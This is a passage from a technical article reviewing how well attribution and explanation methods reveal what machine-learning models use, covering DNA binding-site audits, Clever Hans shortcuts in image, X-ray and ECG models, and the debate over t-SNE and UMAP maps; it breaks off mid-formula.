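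Gradients pose a separate problem because, unlike a pixel's brightness, a DNA letter cannot change by a small amount. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, note that gradients therefore describe the model's behaviour at inputs that are not DNA sequences, which adds noise to the attributions. Even a model with excellent test scores can respond erratically to small changes, because its training rewarded accurate predictions but not smoothness.

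### How far the methods agreed

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods in pairs, ignoring whether scores were positive or negative. On one CTCF sequence, integrated gradients concentrated almost all the attribution in a single sharp peak. In-silico mutagenesis produced a few isolated peaks, and LIME produced noisy scores across the whole sequence.

Averaged over models and factors, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for in-silico mutagenesis and LIME. Integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian were practically uncorrelated, at −0.021.

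Two methods can have a low rank correlation and still agree about the binding site, because most letters lie outside the site and the order of unimportant letters may be little more than noise. If two methods place the same 10 letters of a 200-letter sequence at the top and rank the other 190 at random, their expected rank correlation is only about 0.14, even though they agree completely about the site.

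The other measure compares only the 20 highest-scoring positions from each method. It divides the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, if one method chooses positions 91 to 110 and another chooses 98 to 117, they share 13 positions (98 to 110) and together cover 27, so the overlap is 13/27, or 0.48.

The highest average overlap was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. As the example shows, an overlap just under 0.5 means that about 13 of each method's 20 positions also appear on the other's list, although Zhou and colleagues read it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Two random lists from a 200-letter sequence would share 2 positions on average, an overlap of about 0.05. The best pair therefore agreed far more than expected by chance, but a biologist deciding which letters to mutate would still get a noticeably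 different list from each method.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in other fields, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

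Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between methods on several kinds of data. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the units being scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on image patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 on single pixels. In 86 percent of the responses to a survey about conflicting explanations, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

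Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since some measure sensitivity to a change while others divide a total among the features, as Nagai and colleagues point out. Methods with similar formulas may agree only because they share weaknesses, so agreement does not prove that they are right. On tabular data about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input but disagreed strongly with the plain gradient.

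### Overlap with the known sites

To compare attributions with UniBind, Zhou and colleagues looked at every stretch of DNA as long as the known site and picked the one with the highest total attribution score. They then calculated the fraction of the known site that this stretch covered. If a ten-letter site starts at position 100 and the best stretch starts at position 104, they share six letters and the overlap is 0.6.

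The table shows the results for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models. It also shows the share of all sequences, bound and unbound, that have a site listed in UniBind, calculated from the dataset sizes Zhou and colleagues report.

| Factor | Test accuracy | Sequences with a known site | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0% | 41% | Median above 0.5 for all five methods |
| GATA1 | 94.1% | 35% | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
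| MAX | 88.5% | 26% | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | 11% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 85.3% | 5% | Near 0 |

The CTCF results show that the methods can find a site when the motif is strong. MAX was meant to be equally easy, but the methods did no better on it than on GATA1. The position of the sites may also have contributed to the good CTCF result. Each bound sequence is centred on the summit of its peak, and UniBind looks for sites near summits, so an attribution map that was always highest in the middle would score better than chance without any information from the model.

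Low overlap in single sequences does not always prevent the discovery of a motif. Nagai and colleagues describe TF-MoDISco, a program that collects high-scoring stretches from many sequences and clusters them into recurring patterns. If the attributions for GATA1 fall on the site in a fair number of sequences and scatter elsewhere in the rest, the program might still find the motif from thousands of sequences. This is much less likely for SP1 and TBP, where the attributions hardly ever coincided with the sites.

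### When a faithful explanation misses the motif

The results for SP1 and TBP could mean either that the attribution methods failed or that they faithfully described models that do not use the motif.

Suppose a model predicts that SP1 binds whenever a 200-letter sequence contains at least 100 Gs and Cs, and one sequence contains 140. A faithful explanation would give equal credit to all 140. The highest-scoring ten-letter stretch would then be any run of ten Gs and Cs, which may be far from the known site. In that case, the explanation would overlap poorly with the known site because it accurately describes how the model makes its prediction.

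The training data make such a model plausible. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but do not mention matching them by base composition. Any excess of G and C around SP1 sites would therefore help a model separate the two groups. The table also shows that UniBind lists a site for only 5 percent of the TBP sequences, so even if half of all the sequences were bound, about nine in ten of the bound ones would have no listed site. Some of these may contain sites that UniBind missed, but if most lack the motif, a model can reach 85 percent accuracy only by using something else.

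Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on data that mostly excluded this shortcut. They generated random 200-letter sequences, all with the same letter frequencies, and inserted motifs for GATA1 and another factor, TAL1. They then trained a network to detect GATA1 motifs, TAL1 motifs, and the two together. When the network had to detect both motifs, one version of DeepLIFT highlighted both, while integrated gradients occasionally missed one. Success on such data shows that a method can find a motif the network uses, but networks trained on real peaks may not use one.

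Zhou and colleagues suspect that base composition confounds the explanations for SP1 and TBP. Elsewhere they say that if a model used such a shortcut, its explanations would highlight it, but they still count the poor overlap with known binding sites as a failure of interpretation. For a biologist who wants to find binding sites, the poor overlap is a failure whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. The remedy depends on which one it is, because a better attribution method cannot recover a motif that the model ignores.

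### Deleting and restoring letters

A deletion test checks an explanation against the model, without using the known sites. Zhou and colleagues replaced the letters of a sequence with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the scores are faithful, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly, so the area under its curve should be small. The insertion test starts from a sequence of Ns and restores the highest-scoring letters first, so faithful scores should make the probability rise quickly.

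For CTCF on NTv3, in-silico mutagenesis caused the steepest fall, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian caused the slowest fall, although both located the CTCF site reasonably well. An explanation can therefore look right to a biologist but rank the letters less faithfully than another explanation does. Across the five factors, integrated gradients usually did best, though results differed greatly between sequences.

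For SP1 and TBP, the area was close to its maximum of 1 for all five methods, so none of them found letters whose removal made much difference. The methods may not be at fault, because the letter-counting model's prediction would also survive some deletions. In the example, deleting the 20 highest-scoring letters would leave 120 Gs and Cs, and the prediction would not change until the 41st deletion.

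However, the letter-counting model would not produce an area close to 1 if the masking continues to the end of the sequence. Its prediction would be 1 for about a fifth of the deletions and 0 afterwards, giving an area of roughly 0.2. For the area to approach 1, the model must keep predicting binding when most of the sequence is Ns. Either all five methods ranked the decisive letters near the bottom, or the models tend to predict binding for nearly blank sequences. The deletion test alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

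More direct experiments on the model could show whether a prediction depends on the motif. Shuffling the letters of an SP1 sequence preserves its base composition and usually destroys the motif, so a prediction that does not change after shuffling does not depend on the motif. Nagai and colleagues describe two further tests, which need no attribution method. Researchers can remove a motif to see whether the prediction needs it, or insert it into many random sequences and average the effect to see whether the motif is enough to produce the prediction. Averaging reduces the risk that an accidental pattern in one of the random sequences produces the result.

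### Removing and retraining

Deletion tests share a weakness of SHAP and LIME, because a masked sequence is unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may change because an important letter is missing, or only because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained a network that recognised 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs, then replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 percent. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed, but the original network could not use it in that form.

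Hooker and colleagues' test, remove-and-retrain, masks the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image and trains new networks from scratch. If the attributions identified informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. To demonstrate the advantage of retraining, they used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the answer, and the worst possible ranking, which removed the useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

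On three photograph datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of an image, one averaging their squares and the other taking their variance, did much better, but plain SmoothGrad did not.

The most serious of retraining's other problems is that it tests a different network from the one the attributions explained. In the two-gene example, a model may use only x1. If researchers remove x1 and retrain, the new model can use x2 and predict equally well, so the test makes a correct explanation look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend removing features in several steps to look for a sudden drop. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also warns that a retrained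 network can use the positions of the missing pixels. For instance, if a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the network can recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training new networks on the altered data. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Zhou and colleagues did not retrain their models, so the unfamiliar Ns may account for part of their deletion results. But retraining would have measured how much information about the answer remained in the data after the removal, not what the original models used.

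### A survey of 3,575 papers

Zhou and colleagues also examined how geneticists use these methods. They searched a large database for papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mention both interpretability and genetic or related data, and found 3,575. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each paper and recorded which methods it used, how its authors checked the results, and how many successes and failures they reported. The researchers gave the model ten worked examples and had it check its answers against the paper in a second pass.

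Eighty-six percent of the papers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the result, and only 2.81 percent, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to test it. Most showed one to three successful examples, typically without reporting how many others were examined or whether any had failed.

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 papers by hand and agreed with the language model on 98 percent of the entries. Agreement was lowest, at 96 percent, for how the authors had checked their results. That 4 percent disagreement is larger than the reported 2.81 percent share of papers with laboratory experiments, so the reported share is less precise than it appears. Such papers are evidently rare, but their true share could be half or double the reported one.

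The search terms also create some uncertainty because they included "attention mechanism", a standard component of many models whether or not anyone interprets it. If some of the 3,575 papers never tried to explain a model, the percentages do not describe interpretability research alone. The main finding would probably still hold even if the 86 percent figure were off by a lot.

The audit shows why one to three examples are poor evidence. Zhou and colleagues print one sequence in which LIME's highest scores coincide with the known site and another in which they lie entirely outside it. For most of the five factors, failures were far more common than successes, but a researcher with thousands of sequences could easily find three successes even for those factors.

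### The proposed guidelines

Zhou and colleagues compare the situation to medicine, where trials must report harmful effects as well as cures. They group their recommendations by the effort required.

| Effort | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Use at least three methods of different kinds and report how far they agree. Compare them with random scores and shuffled sequences. Choose a numerical measure before looking at the explanations, and report its distribution over all test cases. |
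| Moderate | Run deletion tests against a random ranking. Repeat the evaluation for confident and uncertain predictions, different base compositions and different types of DNA. |
| High | Choose laboratory targets at random from the whole range of scores, and register them in advance. Include controls and report every result. |

They regard the low-effort steps as a minimum for any study that reports explanations, and these steps would have exposed the failures on SP1 and TBP. Their advice about random rankings is also sound, but their deletion results only compare the five methods with one another, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance the best method was.

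The weakest recommendation is to stop if the methods strongly disagree. Zhou and colleagues set no threshold for strong disagreement, and the low agreement in their audit was not limited to particular factors. A reader who followed the recommendation strictly might therefore have abandoned CTCF, even though all five methods usually found at least half of its binding site. It would be more useful to treat disagreement as a reason to test the model directly, for instance by removing the disputed letters.

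Zhou and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that the mathematical guarantees that lead some researchers to trust integrated gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT don't ensure that the highlighted letters matter biologically. A guarantee such as completeness concerns the arithmetic of the scores, and they cite the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues in support. They also argue against relying on biologists to judge the maps by eye, because people tend to notice the cases that match their expectations and a map can match known biology by coincidence. High accuracy can't replace testing the maps against known binding sites either, because a model can achieve it with base composition.

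Zhou and colleagues argue that general machine-learning benchmarks for explanations lack features peculiar to DNA, such as combinations of short motifs and uneven base composition. A method that finds the right part of a photograph may therefore still miss a six-letter site. Their own results may not generalize either, because the audit covers one task and five transcription factors, two of them chosen because base composition might mislead a model. The near-total failure on SP1 and TBP is a warning that explanations may also fail for similar factors, but it is not an estimate of how often they fail across genetics.

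The last objection is that only laboratory work counts, and Zhou and colleagues agree that it often gives the strongest evidence. But a laboratory can usually test only a handful of predictions, and if researchers choose the most convincing ones, they learn nothing about the rest. Under the guidelines, researchers therefore choose targets from the whole range of scores, including known sites that the method scored as unimportant.

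## Shortcuts in horse photographs and chest X-rays

Explaining every prediction in a dataset keeps a researcher from picking out only the flattering examples, but it can produce thousands of heat maps, too many to study one by one. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a computer to sort the heat maps into groups, then examined the groups. One of their models recognised many horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph.

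Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. A model shows a Clever Hans effect if it gets the right answers by using an irrelevant cue that happens to correlate with them. Held-out data from the same source usually contain the same cue, so the test score stays high.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. The relevance of neuron i is

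Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where j runs over the neurons in the layer above, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j, usually its activation times the weight of the connection. Each neuron thus hands its relevance down in proportion to what it received from below.

Suppose the leaf model's output for "diseased" is 10, of which one hidden neuron contributed 6 and another 4. The first neuron got two thirds of its input from pixel A and one third from pixel B, so it passes 4 to A and 2 to B. The second neuron got all its input from B, so it passes all 4 to B. Pixel A ends with a score of 4 and pixel B with 6, which add up to the output of 10.

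The fractions that each neuron passes down add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the output. One common variant of the rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, which can make the sum slightly off.

A relevance map can misrepresent how the model made its prediction even when the relevance scores add up to the correct total. Relevance propagation also tends to do badly in the random-weight tests, so the case for the horse shortcut depends mainly on experiments with altered photographs.

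### The source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The older design, a Fisher vector classifier, summarises small patches of the image statistically and computes a weighted sum. The other was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above those without, was 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 percent for the network.

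The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from the same online picture library. Researchers had used the photo collection for years without noticing the tags.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". These tests do not depend on the heat maps being right. The tests used only a few pictures, but results from the whole test set agree with them. The classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, and the network did not.

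Such a comparison of success rates can mislead when used alone. Both models also found more of the horses in pictures with show-jumping hurdles, but according to the heat maps, only the Fisher classifier relied on the hurdles. The network's maps highlighted the horses, which were easy to recognize in these pictures because the photographers had caught them head-on in mid-jump.

The Fisher classifier relied on other shortcuts like this. It recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

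### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which is slow. They then developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to do most of the searching automatically:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of one class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the maps to the same size, in this case a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps.
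4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links, and look for a sudden jump between them.
5. Divide the maps into clusters and have a person look at examples from each.

The fourth step estimates how many groups there are. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The matrix is L = D − W. If v assigns a number to every map, then

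vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all links. The result is 0 only if linked maps always have the same number. When the maps form two groups without any link between them, each group can have its own number, and L has two eigenvalues of 0. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of separate groups.

If ten maps form two groups of five, with links between all the maps within a group and no links between the groups, the eigenvalues are two 0s and eight 5s. If a single link joins the two groups, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.30, and the next is still 5. The large jump after the second eigenvalue (an eigengap) still indicates two groups. With more links between the groups, the jump shrinks until it no longer indicates a clear number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

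For the Fisher classifier's horse maps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers looked at the clusters and described four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright pictures
- detecting the tag in wide pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of a riding show

Two of the four are the same cue. They probably separated because the tag falls in different grid cells depending on the picture's shape.

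The same analysis of the photographs themselves found a single connected group, arranged by scene and colour. The network's relevance maps also formed one group. The tag clusters therefore depended on how the Fisher classifier used the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, but only to display the result.

SpRAy can also help researchers choose which classes to examine first. Among the 20 classes, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue for the Fisher classifier, a sign of separate groups. The two models were about equally good at horses, so comparing their scores class by class would have drawn attention to birds, dogs and sheep instead.

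### Blue strips around the aeroplanes

The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was an easy test. The aeroplane pictures were a harder test, because SpRAy revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. This produces plain blue strips around an aeroplane in flight. The eigenvalues for the network's relevance maps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster of maps had high relevance along the top and bottom edges.

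To test whether the strips mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled them in other ways. In aeroplane pictures, random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" the most, followed by a random plain colour and then sky blue. In pictures without aeroplanes, a suitable plain colour raised the score, and did so more at the top and bottom of wide pictures than at the sides of upright ones. This second experiment is more convincing because those pictures contained no aeroplane for the change to hide or reveal. But the strips did not decide most answers, because the network relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

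SpRAy was less successful with the Fisher classifier's aeroplane shortcut. The classifier responded to empty sky in the upper part of the picture, but the eigenvalues gave little sign of this because a cue that a model uses in most pictures of a class does not divide them into clear groups.

### Why a model finds two X-rays similar

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs an output to start from, such as the score for "horse". A foundation model, which researchers reuse for many tasks, may produce only a representation. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues therefore explained why such a model treats two inputs as similar in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint 2024, journal publication 2025).

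They measured similarity by multiplying the matching numbers in the two representations and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to explain each number separately. It then gives a score to every pair made of a patch p in the first image and a patch q in the second:

B(p, q) = Σₖ R(p, k) × R′(q, k)

Here R(p, k) is the relevance of patch p for the k-th number in the first representation, and R′(q, k) is the relevance of patch q for the k-th number in the second.

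Suppose each X-ray's representation is a single number, 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so their similarity is 20. A text label accounts for 4 of the 5 in the first X-ray and 3 of the 4 in the second, and the lungs account for the remaining 1 in each.

| | Label in second X-ray (3) | Lungs in second X-ray (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Label in first X-ray (4) | 12 | 4 |
| Lungs in first X-ray (1) | 3 | 1 |

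The four scores add up to 20. The two labels together account for 12 of that and the lungs for only 1, so the model rates these X-rays as similar mostly because both have a label.

### COVID-19 in two collections

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public collection on GitHub. The NIH images come from one hospital and date from 1992 to 2015, before COVID-19, so all are negative. The GitHub images come from many sources, and 342 of them are positive.

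PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained to match medical images with their captions, turned each X-ray into a representation, and a simple classifier learned to detect COVID-19 from these representations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on positive and negative images, was 88.6 percent. The classifier got every NIH test image right, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2 percent, and it misclassified 40 percent of the negative GitHub images as positive.

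The composition of the test set helps explain the good overall score. The set contained 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative images, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. A classifier that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have a balanced accuracy of 82 percent without using any signs of disease. On the GitHub images alone, it would score 50 percent. The real classifier did better than that, so it had learned more than the source, though not necessarily anything about lungs.

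In the example pairs that Kauffmann and colleagues examined with BiLRP, the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays came from text-like annotations in both images. Relevance maps for the classifier also highlighted annotations, and those that counted against COVID-19 were usually in the upper right corner. The classifier often classified negative GitHub images as positive, possibly because their annotations differed from those on the NIH images, which made up most of the negative training examples.

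The classifier could hardly avoid taking over the representation's faults. Its score for an X-ray x is equivalent to

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ s(x, xᵢ) + θ

where s(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between x and the training image xᵢ, and αᵢ and θ are numbers learned in training. If the similarities depend on text, the prediction does too. Any other classifier of this type built on the same representation has the same problem.

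Unlike comparing accuracy by source, BiLRP needs neither the diagnoses nor a record of where each image came from. But the evidence is weaker than for the horses. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report removing the text from the X-rays to see whether the answers changed, and the two collections may also differ in their scanners and patients. The false positive rate is also imprecise, since it corresponds to 10 of 25 images and is compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 60 percent. The results show that the classifier works much worse on the mixed collection, and text is a plausible reason.

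### Adding a logo, then repairing the model

The same study did include a direct test in its truck experiment, which used CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was developed. In the BiLRP explanations, CLIP seemed to treat two garbage trucks as similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues added such a logo to 400 test pictures of eight kinds of truck. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent, and 55.1 percent of its errors were now trucks misclassified as garbage trucks.

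Two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, lost at most 0.3 points. Both had learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture, without captions. CLIP had learned to match pictures with text from the internet, and a logo often helps with that task. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins had a different weakness in pictures of fish, where they focused on the people holding the fish.

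To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map records where in the picture one learned filter responds.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

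Removing five or ten maps eliminated nearly all of the loss. Removing 20 made the model insensitive to the logo but less accurate on all pictures. The re-test supports the explanation, because removing the parts that respond to text removed the weakness. The researchers did not try the same repair on the X-ray classifier, so it is not known from this test whether it would work there.

The researchers also examined programs that detect faulty products by comparing a photograph with pictures of sound ones. One program had an F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, of 0.92 out of 1. Its explanations showed that it relied partly on fine graininess across the whole picture. When the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method that removes the graininess, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent. Blurring every picture before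 training and testing raised the score to 0.93.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a score for measuring this kind of problem. The score is the detector's AUROC minus the agreement between its heat map and the defects that people had marked in product photographs. One detector for toothbrush defects had an AUROC of 96.4 percent but an agreement of only about 20 percent, giving a "Clever Hans score" of 76. An inaccurate heat map would also raise the score, even if the detector were sound.

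### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these cases, researchers had pictures that contained the cue and recognised it when they saw it highlighted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help a user who does not know what to look for.

They trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade X-rays of knees, and to recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. To test whether a model relied on this cue, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if it then moved more than 85 percent of those pictures into the class with the planted cue. A normal model moved fewer than 10 percent.

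They then compared attribution maps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. The table shows their results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a model that uses the tag, compared with the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Map of a normal model, compared with the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
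| Maps of the two models for X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it, so a user could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

The last row represents a user who has only X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user, but the numbers do not clearly support this. By their own rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ for three of the methods. The similarity between the maps of two normal models is missing, and it would show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

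Their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is easier to interpret. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for use. Those who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a model that used one a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies through examples, so the user must already suspect a particular shortcut.

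In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information than people notice. They criticise the similarity scores because, in a simple test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1 for ideal maps. Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes, then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model by their explanations.

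On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time using heat maps, depending on the cue, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 80 to 89 percent when each explanation instead listed the most influential training pictures. It often succeeded even with pictures that did not contain the cue. But the classifier had learned from many models with exactly the same shortcut, and a person looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Like a successful probe, the result shows that the information is present but not how a scientist could find it.

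### When grouping helps

SpRAy avoids one of the difficulties in the 2022 study because a researcher does not have to suspect the cue beforehand. The researcher computes maps for every training picture of a class, including any that contain the cue. This is how researchers found the blue strips.

The cue must still leave a pattern that grouping can detect. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so a tag that is always in the same corner produces similar maps, while one that moves may not. A blurred background has no single location, so SpRAy may miss it. If every horse photograph had the same tag, there might be only one cluster, and the researcher would have to notice the corner in an average map.

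The method can also miss very small groups. For 10,000 leaf photographs, linking each map to log n others (using the natural logarithm) gives about nine links per map. If twelve leaves had a paper tag, their maps could all link only to one another and form a separate group. If only five leaves were tagged, each of their maps would have at least five links to maps of untagged leaves, and the method might not separate the group from the rest.

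A cluster of attribution maps does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The maps may highlight a tag that the model ignores, so the tagged pictures could form a cluster even if the model is sound. Cutting out the tag or pasting it into other pictures can show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

Grouping can also reveal legitimate differences within the data. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, tested this on artificial data in which only feature A was informative for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. Their method, GAM, ranks the features of each case by importance and groups cases with similar rankings. It divided 2,000 test cases into groups of 953 and 1,047, one with nearly all the importance on A and the other with nearly all on B. A single average would have given the two features about equal importance,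 which was wrong for every case. However, GAM ignores whether an importance score is positive or negative, so it cannot separate cases that differ only in the direction of a feature's effect.

### Two kinds of heart attack

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) compared clusters of attributions with clusters of a model's hidden features. The model had learned to recognise heart attacks from 12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, without being told which part of the heart was damaged. The researchers knew the location of the damage for 702 attacks at the front of the heart and 1,250 at the bottom, and tested whether clustering could recover it.

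| What they clustered | Recordings in the right group |
|---|---|
| Attributions | 90% |
| The heartbeats themselves | 75% |
| Hidden features | 61% |

Putting all the recordings in one group would be right for 64 percent of them, so the clusters of hidden features were of no use here. The attributions did much better, but the comparison has limits. Wagner and colleagues used the known answers to choose the best clustering method and settings for each row, which a researcher looking for unknown groups could not do. They had also aligned the heartbeats, so a given position in every attribution map matched the same moment of the beat. The hidden features were taken after the network had pooled information over time, so they may have lost some of what distinguishes the two kinds of attack.

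Before clustering, Wagner and colleagues had checked four attribution methods on models trained to predict the height of a particular wave in the heartbeat. A sensible attribution map should highlight that wave. Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the largest spike, even when the model was predicting the height of a different wave. The researchers acknowledge that the models might have used the spike as a reference point for locating other parts of the heartbeat. Only the gradient highlighted the right wave in every experiment, and they used it for the clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the reverse in networks that play video games, where relevance propagation highlighted the ball and the gradient highlighted the area around it.

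Wagner and colleagues then clustered recordings that shared the same specific diagnosis, a heart attack affecting the front of the heart and the wall between its lower chambers. One cluster showed signs of damage through the full thickness of the heart muscle, and the other showed milder changes. In one of their two models, women made up 69 percent of the milder cluster, compared with 53 percent of all recordings with this diagnosis. A closer review of ten of the women's recordings found that doctors would now class them as normal variants, although the standards used when the dataset was made counted them as heart attacks.

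## The dispute over two-dimensional maps of single cells

People can't visualize data with hundreds of dimensions, so researchers looking for groups in a dataset often reduce it to a two-dimensional map first. This is especially common in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. A program then draws each cell as a dot, and cells with similar gene activity form clusters. Researchers make the same kind of map for the representations inside language models.

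In 2023, two researchers argued that these maps distort the data too much to be useful even for exploration. To support this, they made a map shaped like an elephant, which scored about as well as the usual ones. A 2024 reply defended the maps, using different measures on the same data.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Most of the maps come from two methods, t-SNE and UMAP. Biologists usually first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and leaves about 50 numbers per cell.

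t-SNE then converts distances into neighbour scores. Seen from cell i, the score of cell j is

P(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

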